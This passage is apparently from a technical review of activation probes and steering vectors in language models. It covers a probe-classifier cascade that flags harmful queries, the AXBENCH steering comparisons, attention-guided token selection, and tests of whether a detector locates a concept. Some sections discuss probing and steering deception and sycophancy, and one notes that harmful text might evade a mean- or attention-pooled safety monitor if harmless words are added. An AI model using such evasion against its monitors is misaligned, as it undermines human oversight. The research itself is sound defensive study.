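Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe ran on every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weighted the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, which is fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on. The cascade used about one fortieth of the compute needed to run an earlier Haiku-based classifier on every exchange.

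A cascade corrects false alarms more easily than dilution. If the probe gives a long harmful text a confidently low score, the text is never passed to the larger classifier. A rule that sometimes gives a harmless phrase a high score may therefore be better for the first stage than one that dilutes a harmful passage by averaging.

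## Steering directions learned from sequence labels

Researchers often compute steering directions from the same passage labels they use to train detectors, so they are equally unsure which tokens carry the concept. Steering is more demanding than detection because a steering direction pushes the output towards every difference it contains between positive and negative texts, including differences unrelated to the concept. Any consistent difference can help a detector, which only has to rank passages correctly.

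### How averaging weakens and tilts a direction

The simplest steering direction is the difference in means between positive and negative texts. Suppose that a share ρ of the tokens in positive texts are witness tokens, and that the concept shifts their activations by c on average. Let b⁺ be the average activation in positive texts without this shift, and b⁻ the average in negative texts. The positive average is then b⁺ + ρc, and the difference in means is

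d = ρc + (b⁺ − b⁻)

Tokens without the concept reduce its contribution from c to ρc. The term b⁺ − b⁻ contains any other differences between the two sets of texts, such as topic, genre or author.

Shrinking alone does little harm, because the researcher can multiply the direction by a larger number, but the other term does not shrink. In the table, c has length 10, and b⁺ − b⁻ has length 1 and is perpendicular to c. The cosine measures how closely d lines up with c, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction).

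| Share of witness tokens | Length of concept part | Length of other part | Cosine of d with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

When 5% of tokens are witness tokens, steering adds twice as much of the unrelated difference as of the concept, and a higher strength increases both. The unrelated part may not harm a detector, and it improves the detector's ranking of test passages if they differ in genre the same way the training passages do.

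Chance adds a further error. Suppose an activation has 4,000 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 across tokens, and each set of texts has 7,200 independent tokens. The difference between the two averages then has a random part with a typical length of about 1.05, which is twice the length of the concept part when 5% of tokens are witness tokens. Using more texts reduces this random error but does not remove a systematic difference in genre or author between the two sets.

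In the training data of Wu and colleagues, the positive texts for each concept come from GPT-4o-mini and share a single genre, while the negative texts come from the model under study and mix ordinary prose, code and mathematics. The difference in means therefore partly reflects which model wrote the text and in what genre.

Matched pairs avoid much of this, because the activations before the first differing word are identical and cancel in the subtraction. Sofroniew and colleagues did not have matched pairs for their emotion stories, so they corrected the directions afterwards. They subtracted the average activation over all emotions from the average for each emotion, which removes what the stories have in common. They then found the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text and removed those from each emotion's direction. The resulting directions generally scored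 highest on the parts of a story that expressed or implied the emotion, even though the labels covered whole stories.

### Where to read and where to add

A researcher chooses token positions once when reading activations to compute the direction and again when adding the direction to the model's activations, and the two choices need not match. Sofroniew and colleagues read activations from their emotion stories, but in one experiment they added the directions only to the words describing an activity, such as formatting data into tables.

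In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers steered half of the activities. They rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the emotion's score predicted the model's preferences without steering. Directions from story-level labels can therefore be used both to predict preferences and to steer them.

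*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested separately which tokens to compute a language's direction from and which tokens to add it to. Computing the direction from an average over all tokens worked better than using only the last token, which is often punctuation. Adding the direction to the worked examples in the prompt gave the highest average accuracy on mathematics questions, although the best position varied between languages.

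How strongly a researcher can steer also depends on which token positions are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used difference-in-means directions and set the maximum strength by position. On a Gemma model, the maximum was 3 for all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for either the last prompt token or the output tokens alone. On a Llama model, the maximum was 80 for either the last prompt token or the output tokens alone. Strengths from experiments that steer different positions are therefore not comparable.

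Adding a direction to every token does not require locating the concept in the text being steered, so uncertainty about its position matters only when computing the direction.

### ReFT-r1 and the AXBENCH results

Wu and colleagues designed a method, ReFT-r1, that learns a single vector w for both detection and steering. It deals with the unknown position by using the highest-scoring tokens. For each training text, it works as follows:

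1. Each token gets a detection score aᵢ = max(0, w·xᵢ).
2. The method averages the k highest scores in the text to get a strength m.
3. It adds mw to the activation of every token.
4. It computes the training loss from the model's predictions after this change.

The loss is

−Σ ln P(yₜ | earlier tokens, with steering) + λ Σ aᵢ

The first sum runs over the tokens of the response, and the second over the tokens outside the top k. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

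Suppose the tokens of "She was furious about it" score 0.2, 0, 3, 1 and 0, and k is 2. The strength m is 2, so every token gets 2w, including "she". The penalty is 0.2λ, all of it from "she". The first term of the loss is lower when adding the vector makes the text more likely, so it trains w to steer. The second term, the penalty, pushes scores outside the top k towards zero, so it trains w to respond to only a few tokens. After training, Wu and colleagues use w the same way as a difference in means.

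To test detection, AXBENCH defines a passage's score as its highest token score, although the paper's results section describes an average. The test passages include difficult negatives that use a related word in another sense. To test steering, the researchers add the direction at 14 strengths while the model answers everyday instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. An answer's score is the harmonic mean of its three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. For each concept, the researchers use five instructions to choose the best strength and five others to measure the score at that strength.

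The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

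ReFT-r1, the difference in means and the linear probe did not differ significantly in how well they detected concepts, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. For the sparse autoencoder, choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training data raised the AUROC by 0.222 but slightly lowered the steering score.

A probe that detects a concept well can still steer badly. Suppose the activations of angry and calm texts differ by (3, 1) on average, and that within each group the first entry has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each entry's mean difference by its variance, which gives weights proportional to (0.33, 1). The classifier relies mostly on the second entry because it is less noisy, although anger changes the first entry three times as much. Adding these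 weights to a calm activation moves it in a direction whose cosine with the mean difference is only 0.6.

ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model at layer 10 (0.633 against 0.698), but on the larger model it reached at most 0.630, while prompting scored about 1.07. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) later trained steering to imitate how a prompt changes activations, and its best version beat prompting on the layer-20 tests of both models. It did so by expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant.

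The low scores of sparse autoencoders are also in dispute. Wu and colleagues suspected that poor descriptions of the features were partly responsible, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

### Choosing a token by its attention to a prefix

The choice of token can determine whether steering appears to work. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested this on 512 concepts, covering fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and places a person might love. Each concept had 400 prompts asking for an opinion on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it." Half of the prompts began with a prefix that evokes the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage."

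All prompts ended with the same four tokens from the chat format: a marker that opens the reply's heading, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the heading, and a line break. Any difference in a token's activations between prompts therefore comes from the earlier text or from the token's position.

The researchers computed a direction from one of these tokens at a time and added it to every token at nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They mainly used the recursive feature machine, a classifier that finds the direction along which its predictions vary most. The steered model answered five questions per concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fitted the concept. The table gives the share of questions with a fitting answer.

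| Token read | Fears | Moods | Average of all five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

No fixed token worked well for both fears and moods. The results were similar for the difference in means, which averaged between 24.3% and 49.4% with a fixed token and 74.4% with a token chosen using attention.

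With four tokens and 32 layers, there are 4³² possible combinations, far too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead used the model's own attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. At each layer they added up the attention from each of the four tokens to all the prefix tokens. They then selected the token with the highest total in any prompt:

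t = argmaxₜ maxₚ Σⱼ Aₜⱼ(p)

Here Aₜⱼ(p) is the attention from token t to prefix token j in prompt p. Averaging over prompts instead of taking the maximum lowered the success rate from 78.2% to 73.1%. Selecting the token whose activation changed most when the prefix was present also did worse. The researchers suggest that activations can change for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as the shift in position.

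The second improvement by Davarmanesh and colleagues was to use soft labels. Ordinary labels are 1 for both "What is your greatest fear?" and "What color is the sky?" when each follows a prefix about a fear of snakes, though the prefix should affect the first answer much more. The soft label replaces the 1 with the selected token's total attention to the prefix, while prompts without a prefix keep a label of 0. A prompt that barely activates the concept therefore no longer counts as a full example of it.

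Soft labels raised the average from 78.2% to 94.8%. The figure for fears rose from 72.7% to 91.5%, while the figure for moods fell slightly to 96.9%. In one example, the model was steered towards a fear of mushrooms and asked what form a fear would take in a dream. It described a snake when the steering direction was learned from ordinary labels, and a mushroom when it was learned from soft labels.

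Soft labels helped less consistently on larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, they raised the average from 74.7% to 83.0%, but on Llama-3.1-70B they lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as much training data, soft labels did slightly better on Llama-3.1-70B too (84.3% against 83.4%).

The evaluation behind these percentages is more lenient than AXBENCH's because it counts the best answer to each question across all the steering strengths tested. If each of ten strengths independently had a 30% chance of producing a fitting answer, the success rate would be 97%. The soft-label runs on Llama-3.1-8B used ten strengths and the original runs with ordinary labels used six, but this does not explain the gain. When both used the same range of strengths, ordinary labels reached 76% on fears and soft labels reached 92%.

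The method also requires knowing which tokens introduce the concept. The researchers knew this because they wrote the prefix, so they only had to find where the model had carried the information. An ordinary label such as "this review is angry" does not identify any tokens whose incoming attention could be measured. A probe could suggest candidates, but if it selected the wrong words, the attention scores would favour tokens that had received information from those words.

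### When good detection does not bring good steering

Agarwal, whose benchmark compares 19 pooling rules for detection, also steered with a difference in means from each rule. A separate classifier counted the output tokens that expressed the concept, and the measure was

(count with steering − count without steering) / total output tokens

Most averages were within 0.05 of zero. The results for academic tone on Llama-3.1-8B illustrate how little detection predicted steering.

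| Pooling rule | Detection AUROC | Change in concept tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.997 | +0.051 |
| Mean | above 0.999 | +0.044 |
| Attention heads chosen by probe accuracy | above 0.999 | −0.017 |
| Tokens in names | 0.999 | −0.026 |
| First token | 0.489 | −0.054 |

The rule that selects attention heads by probe accuracy was second best at detection across all concepts and models, but its average steering effect was near or below zero on Llama and Gemma. Plain averages steered most consistently, but the effects were small. The first token carries no information about the passage, yet its direction (last row of the table) changed the output as much as the best rule did. An effect of 0.05 on a single concept may therefore have nothing to do with the concept.

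Agarwal concludes that the gap between detection and steering reflects a fundamental limit of the models' representations, which better pooling cannot overcome. The main evidence is that the gap persisted across pooling rules. But all of these directions were differences in means, and Agarwal steered at the layer that was best for detection. The gap could therefore come from how the directions were computed or where they were applied, rather than from the representations.

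Agarwal measured detection with a logistic regression probe but steered with the difference in means, so the comparison also involves two different vectors. A high AUROC shows that some direction separates the pooled activations, but it is only weak evidence about the direction added during steering.

The choice of layer may matter more. For Llama, the best detection layer was 31, at the end of the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector added at the last layer behaves like token substitution, because it directly raises the probability of the tokens it resembles. No later layers remain to turn the concept into suitable wording. In the AXBENCH results for Gemma-2-9B, the steering score of the difference in means fell from 0.322 at layer 20 to 0.158 at layer 31, while its AUROC fell only from 0.955 to 0.921. However, Agarwal steered Mistral at a middle layer, so this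 explanation is weaker there.

Estimation error may also explain why some concepts seem hard to steer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) identifies removable sources of error, such as disagreement between prompt pairs, that can make a concept look harder to steer than it is. Davarmanesh and colleagues successfully steered 75% of answers about fears when they read the token just before the word "assistant", but would have steered only 9% if they had read only "assistant" itself. They might then have concluded that the model had no usable representation of fears. Dilution could cause similar errors in Agarwal's passages of 300 to 500 tokens, though less so for concepts such as hedging, where the negatives are rewritten versions of the same passages, so much of the background cancels.

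Some evidence is closer to Agarwal's view. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction separated real from invented subjects with an AUROC of 1.000 but did not control whether the model hallucinated about them. A cosine measuring how closely the detection direction matched control was only 0.12 to 0.20 in all four models. Yet rotating the direction raised the rate of one intended response from 13% to 60%, so the activations allowed more control than the detection direction provided. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains such failures by the need for a direction to lead the model towards words that express the concept, which it may not do even when the concept is present in the activations.

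Prompting gives another reason to doubt a fundamental limit. Agarwal found that prompting worked at least as well as steering on the concepts that were hardest to detect, such as contrast and causation. A prompt influences the output through the model's activations, so some change to the activations must be able to produce the same effect, even if a single fixed vector cannot. Agarwal's results therefore support the narrower conclusion that differences in means from pooled passages steer poorly at the layers best for detection. Steering at other layers, with vectors trained to steer, would test the limit better.

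### Steering with mean-pooled and attention-pooled directions

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, by Bajwa and Poesio, is the most direct comparison of pooling rules for both probing and steering. They studied three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. They steered with the difference in means of averaged activations, the weights of a logistic regression trained on averaged activations, and the value vector of an attention probe.

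They chose the detection and steering layers separately, and the two often differed. High-stakes situations were easiest to detect at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. For deception, the best steering layers, 11 to 15, included the detection layer, 12. These results strengthen the doubt about Agarwal's use of layer 31 in the base version of the same model.

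Bajwa and Poesio measured steering in two ways. In the first, the model reads a transcript without the behaviour while the researchers steer the transcript's tokens, and then answers whether the behaviour is present. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

(D with steering − D without steering) / (D for transcripts with the behaviour − D without steering)

A value of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as switching to a transcript with the behaviour. The table gives results for high-stakes situations in real conversations, which differed from the training data. The steering strength was 2, or twice the average gap between the two classes along the steering direction.

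| Direction | Detection AUROC | Effect on the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean pooling | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.755 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means, mean pooling | 0.737 | 1.34 |

The methods' ranking for steering is the exact reverse of their ranking for detection. This pattern held in part for deception, where logistic regression was best at detection overall and the difference in means was best at steering.

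The results were different for sycophancy, where the replies followed a template, as in "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and differed from candid replies mainly in the final word. Last-token probes detected sycophancy best, with an AUROC of up to 0.879 on a new domain, arithmetic. The attention probe was nearly as good, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer token. The attention probe's direction steered best, with an effect of 0.77 on arithmetic at strength 2. The difference-in-means direction had an erratic effect, which fell to −0.92 at strength 1 before recovering.

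Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to dilution, since averaging mixes the one informative token with many uninformative ones. Dilution explains the weak detection better than the weak steering. In a matched pair of replies, the tokens before the answer have identical activations and cancel, so averaging shortens the difference in means without changing its direction. The steering was not too weak either, because the text became completely incoherent at strength 2. Averaging could still change the direction because in 29% of the candid replies the assistant agreed with a user who was right, and those conversations contain different claims.

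For the second measure, another language model rated the text the model wrote under steering from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The two measures often gave different results. In the high-stakes conversations, the difference in means raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38 at strength 2, despite its large effect on the model's judgement. For sycophancy on arithmetic, it raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42 at strength 1, where the first measure was strongly negative. Coherence fell from 9.21 at strength 0.5 to 4.17 at strength 1. Each rating is an average over only 24 answers, and the researchers did not compare the rater's scores with human ratings.

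They did not steer with any last-token direction, even though one of them was the best detector of sycophancy, partly because such a direction comes from a single position while steering adds it to every position. Davarmanesh and colleagues also took their directions from one token per layer and added them at every position, and their experiments suggest that this mismatch need not prevent steering. Because the last-token directions were not tested, it is unclear whether the attention probe steered sycophancy best because of how it learned its direction or because it was the only one of the three that could put most of its weight on the answer.

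## Testing whether a detector has located the concept

A probe can classify every test passage correctly and still respond to the wrong words. Suppose a company's angry customers all demand refunds, its calm ones never mention them, and its anger probe scores "refund" at 0.95 and "furious" at 0.05. The probe would still have an AUROC of 1 on new messages from the same source, because anger and refund demands occur together there too. Sequence-level labels from this source cannot reveal the error. Finding it requires labels on individual words, altered messages, or messages from a source where anger and refund demands don't always occur together.

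### Four ways to miss the concept

The refund probe has learned correlated context, something that tends to occur alongside the concept. Formatting and length cues cause similar errors, but these cues come from how researchers collected the data. If one language model wrote the positive texts and another wrote the negative ones, a probe may detect the first model's bullet points. If the positive texts are longer, maximum pooling tends to score them higher even when the token scores are random.

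A probe can also detect the right concept but locate it poorly. Activations at later tokens can carry information about earlier ones, so the score may peak at the full stop after "I am furious". The probe may also detect one token with a strong signal and miss the rest of the span, as the SuperActivator results would predict.

| Failure | Flagging passages | Highlighting text | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
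| Correlated context | Errors wherever the association changes | Marks unrelated words | Adds the unrelated topic to the output |
| Formatting or length cue | Errors on texts from other sources | Marks bullet points or line breaks | Changes the format |
| Late summary token | Little harm | Marks a position after the evidence | Often little harm |
| One strong token | Little harm if the passage score is a maximum | Leaves most of the span unmarked | Little harm, unless the direction represents that one word |

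Late tokens can even be the best place to read a steering direction. Davarmanesh and colleagues obtained theirs from chat-format tokens that came after the words introducing the concept. A late peak is also acceptable in a system that sends suspicious passages to a reviewer, but not in a tool that highlights fabricated dates.

### Scoring a small annotated sample

The most direct test compares token scores with words that people have marked:

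1. Draw passages at random, including negative ones, and have annotators mark the concept before they see any scores.
2. In each positive passage, compute the AUROC between marked and unmarked tokens, then average over passages.
3. Compute the same figure for a baseline that uses only token position.
4. Count the tokens in negative passages that score above the threshold.

Step 2 compares tokens only within a passage because pooling tokens across passages can raise the AUROC of a probe that only distinguishes positive passages from negative ones. Suppose half the passages are positive, annotators mark 10% of the tokens in them, and a probe gives 0.9 to every token in a positive passage and 0.1 to every token in a negative one. Its AUROC within positive passages is 0.5, because it scores marked and unmarked tokens the same. Pooling the tokens of all passages raises the AUROC to 0.76, because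 more than half of the unmarked tokens come from negative passages and so score lower than the marked ones.

A map can rank words well and still need a better threshold. Bujel and colleagues scored words by the attention they received from a single head in their sentence classifier. For expressions of uncertainty, the ranking's mean average precision was 79.8%, compared with 14.2% for random scores. This measure is 100% when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. But F1 was only 25.6%, although they had tuned the threshold on marked words.

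A map that agrees well with the annotators is useful to readers, but the language model may not use the information at those tokens. Poor agreement may mean that the map is wrong, or only that its peak falls just after the marked span. A second score that also counts peaks up to three tokens late as matches would distinguish these cases.

Small samples leave wide margins of error. For example, a human annotator agreed with the labels of Obeso and colleagues on 84% of 50 items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 92%.

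### Moving the passage through neutral text

Researchers can avoid annotation by inserting the concept themselves. They might put "I am furious about the delay" at the beginning, middle or end of a 400-token text about gardening, and record the highest-scoring token in each version. If that token is always inside the inserted sentence, the probe is responding to the inserted text. If it always comes a few tokens after the sentence, that suggests the probe relies on a summary token. If it is always at the end of the text, that suggests the probe relies on the last token.

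An abrupt change of subject might raise the scores by itself, so the researcher should also insert neutral sentences, such as one about a bus timetable, and check that the scores don't peak after them.

The test doesn't identify which part of the inserted sentence matters. If the sentence were "I am furious, refund me now", the refund probe's peak would follow it whether the probe detected the refund request or the anger. The inserted text therefore has to leave out the suspected distractor. Success on such artificial texts may also overstate performance on real ones, where the evidence is less distinct from the surrounding text. Making small changes to otherwise coherent text is more realistic. Obeso and colleagues did this with factual errors to check their annotation, and because they recorded each error's position, the same texts could also be used to test a probe.

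### Deleting or replacing the span

In another test, the researcher replaces the highlighted words with neutral ones, runs the language model again, and measures how far the passage score falls. For comparison, the researcher repeats this with the same number of randomly chosen words. Replacing words is usually safer than deleting them, which can leave ungrammatical text unlike the training data.

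To remove the influence of "furious", the researcher has to replace the word in the text and run the language model again. Leaving its activation out of the pooling step is not enough, because later tokens still carry information about the word. If the score stays high when the researcher leaves out the activation but falls when they replace the word, later tokens hold enough evidence for detection. If the score stays high in both cases, the passage may contain other angry words, and the researcher should replace those too.

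If replacing the highlighted words greatly lowers the detector's score, the detector depends on those words, but they may still be the wrong ones. Replacing "refund", for example, would greatly lower the refund probe's score.

Bujel and colleagues compared this kind of influence with human marks. They used LIME, which hides random combinations of words and fits a simple model to the changes in a classifier's output. They gave it 5,000 altered versions of each sentence. LIME's mean average precision was 78.4% for expressions of uncertainty, far above the 14.2% for random scores. For grammatical errors, it was 37.9% on one dataset and 31.4% on another, barely above the 34.0% and 27.0% for random scores. This may be because hiding an incorrect word does not make the sentence correct, so the classifier's output may not change much.

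### Comparing matched passages

Matched negatives are the best test of whether a probe is responding to correlated context instead of the concept. The researcher writes pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "I am furious about the delay, please refund me" and "I am relaxed about the delay, please refund me." A probe that responds only to "refund" gives both versions about the same score, so its AUROC on these pairs falls to about 0.5. Removing the refund request while keeping the anger would show how many angry messages the probe misses.

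If both versions have the same number of tokens, subtracting their scores token by token shows where the difference arises. With causal attention, activations at "I am" cannot depend on later tokens, so a high score there cannot reflect a concept that appears afterward. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found errors of this kind in truth probes trained on the last token. The probes produced high-confidence classifications at "the", "city" and "of", which came before any claim.

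A probe that separates the pairs must be responding to something the rewriting changed, but that may not be the concept. If a language model rewrites only the negative passages, the probe may be detecting the model's style. Having the same model paraphrase the positive passages removes this cue. Both versions of a passage must also be in the training data or both in the test data, to avoid the problem that may have distorted Agarwal's scores.

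### Retraining the probe

The last test is to train the same kind of probe several times and measure how well the token scores agree within each passage. It matters most for maximum and attention pooling, because their results can depend on the starting weights, as happened in the experiments by Haab and colleagues.

A regularized logistic regression on averaged activations passes this test too easily, because its loss has a single minimum and every random seed leads to nearly the same map. Training on different samples of passages is more informative, but agreement still shows only that the map is stable, since ten refund probes trained on the company's messages would all highlight the word "refund".

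An individual map can also highlight an instance by chance. The highest of 400 random background scores would typically get a p-value of about 0.001 from a significance test that ignored how it was chosen. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) addresses this problem for attention maps of tissue images. Its test compares a highlighted instance with a reference instance and corrects for having selected both from the data. A significant result means that the instance stands out, but not necessarily because it contains the concept.

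### Unit tests for multiple-instance models

The tests so far examine one trained detector, but *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tests training methods, using artificial datasets that work like unit tests in software. Each dataset has a correct solution and a wrong one that is easy to learn, and the test data reverse the pattern that the wrong one relies on.

Their main test checks whether a model follows the standard MIL assumption. Every bag contains background instances, which are random vectors centred on 0. Positive bags also contain one to four positive instances, which are either more spread out or centred on 1. During training, every negative bag contains a "poison" instance centred on −10, which is very easy to recognize. In the test data, the poison occurs in the positive bags instead.

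This change doesn't affect a model that has learned to look for positive instances, but a model that has learned to call a bag positive unless it contains poison will now label positive bags negative and negative bags positive. Raff and Holt count a model as failing if its AUROC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing. In the customer messages, the equivalent would be a probe that treats the absence of "thanks" as a sign of anger.

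Two further tests use bags that are positive only if they contain two different concepts. One again adds poison to the negative bags in training and to the positive bags in testing. In the other, negative bags contain one or two instances of a single concept in training and 35 to 40 in testing, which misleads a model that has learned to count instances without distinguishing the concepts. The table gives the AUROC on test bags for some of the methods.

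| Method | One concept, poison | Two concepts, poison | Two concepts, changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net: scores each instance, takes the maximum | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| MI-Net: merges instances, then classifies | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling (Ilse and colleagues) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL: instances exchange information | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL: infers instance labels | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
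| SIL: copies the bag label to each instance | 0.998 | 0.732 | 0.180 |

The three methods with an AUROC of 0 on the main test had classified the training bags perfectly. mi-Net's failures on the other two tests are less serious, because its designers intended it only for the standard assumption.

SIL is a form of broadcast labelling that isn't designed to respect the MIL assumption, yet it passes the main test. This fits Doran and Ray's results on copied labels. Raff and Holt conclude that the tests can prove a method invalid but not correct. All the scores are for whole bags, so even a perfect result doesn't measure localization.

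The main test is whether adding an instance can lower a bag's score. It cannot with the maximum or noisy-OR, but it can with the mean. It can also with an attention probe, which can give a word such as "thanks" both most of its weight and a strongly negative value score. An attacker may therefore be able to hide harmful text by adding harmless words. In a language model, taking the maximum over token scores gives only partial protection, because words added before the harmful text change the harmful text's activations. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) points out that Raff and Holt did not examine dependence between instances.

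Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, attribute the failures to an unconstrained layer after pooling, which can turn the absence of something into positive evidence. Their own model compares the instances with several learned concept vectors. For each vector it keeps the best match in the bag, and the weakest of these matches determines the bag's score. It passed all three tests, with AUROCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915. (The algorithm printed in the paper takes the minimum over instances instead, which would not respect the assumption.)

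Respecting the assumption did not always improve detection. On four of six medical imaging datasets, the published AUROC for DSMIL, a method Dhrubo and colleagues consider invalid, was higher than their own model's. They argue that such methods gain from signals that may not hold outside the laboratory. This is plausible, but their benchmarks don't include a change of setting that would test it.

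In *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a simpler check by giving the trained network one instance at a time. They trained an attention-based network, including the layers that compute image features, on bags of photographs. Its accuracy on single photographs was above chance in the early rounds of training and then fell to chance. They attribute the fall to the features drifting when no instance labels constrain them.

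They corrected this by giving each photograph its own provisional label, based on the network's predictions for several altered copies of it. With these labels and a modified attention rule, accuracy came within 5% of full supervision. This drift cannot affect a probe on a fixed language model, because training the probe does not change the model's activations.

### Training with token-level labels

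Marked tokens can also train the probe. Obeso and colleagues did this for fabricated names, dates and citations, using a loss that allows for spans longer than the actual error:

L = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

The first sum is over all tokens, the second is over annotated spans, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. Tokens outside every span have label 0 and weight 1, while tokens inside a span have the span's label and weight 10. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later from the highest-scoring token in each span.

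Suppose the span "born in 2002" is false and its four tokens ("born", "in", "20" and "02") have probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Copying the label to each token gives a total loss of 6.32, nearly all from the three harmless tokens. Using only the span's maximum probability gives a loss of 0.11. This is multiple-instance learning again, but with much smaller bags, since the median span had 5 tokens.

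On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe found 65% of the fabricated items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. Training small additions to the language model as well raised this to 72%. These figures cover only the items that the annotation procedure picked out, so they do not measure how often the probe highlights other words. The loss does little to prevent such errors late in training, because tokens outside the spans stop contributing to it when ω reaches 1.

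The gain from token-level labels is harder to determine. The closest comparison Obeso and colleagues report is with probes trained on short trivia answers, which are much easier to check. On long answers, these probes had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind. But the training texts differ in length and content as well as in annotation. A fair test would use the same long answers to train one probe on marked spans and another on a single label per answer.

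Token-level training can also produce a good detector for whole responses. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes only on factual text, then used them to score solutions to mathematics problems, taking the highest token score in each solution. The probes separated wrong answers from right ones with AUROCs of 0.845 and 0.864 on two Llama models.

### Token labels compared with copied document labels

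Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two kinds of labels more directly. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and wanted to train language models that know little about it by removing medical text from the training data. This required a classifier that could mark medical tokens.

The researchers produced token labels without human annotators. Claude identified about 600 features of a sparse autoencoder as medical. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active at 4 or more standard deviations above their average. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical and not just "catheter". They trained linear probes on these labels, using the activations of small models that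 read the text in both directions.

For comparison, the researchers had Claude label whole documents or sentences, then copied each label to every token in the text. Probes trained on these copied labels were only slightly worse at classifying tokens than probes trained on token-level labels. The true difference may be even smaller, because the test's correct answers came from the same autoencoder procedure as the token-level training labels. When the researchers used the probes to filter data and trained language models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data, the probes trained on copied labels again did slightly worse, and their disadvantage grew with model size.

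Broadcast labelling suits medicine because medical documents contain many medical words, and the ordinary words around them are also common in other documents. Copied labels provide much less information about a fabricated date in an otherwise correct answer, because most of the words labelled as fabricated are correct.

Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents helped much more than training on token labels did. With token filtering, a 1.8-billion-parameter model did no better on medical text than a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical ability. A probe trained on copied document labels can also make decisions about single tokens, so much of this benefit may be available without token labels.

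### Cost, noise and mixed labels

Researchers need fewer new token labels if they can reuse labels across models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B with annotated answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC for a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Linear probes for three other models reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 with 2,000 annotated answers per model, fewer than the main experiments used.

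The annotation was noisy. When it missed a fabricated item entirely, the loss limited the effect on training by giving that item's tokens only a tenth of the weight of annotated ones. Evaluating the probes with labels from a stronger annotator, Claude Opus 4, changed the AUROC by only about 0.01. But both annotators are Claude models, so they may share some mistakes.

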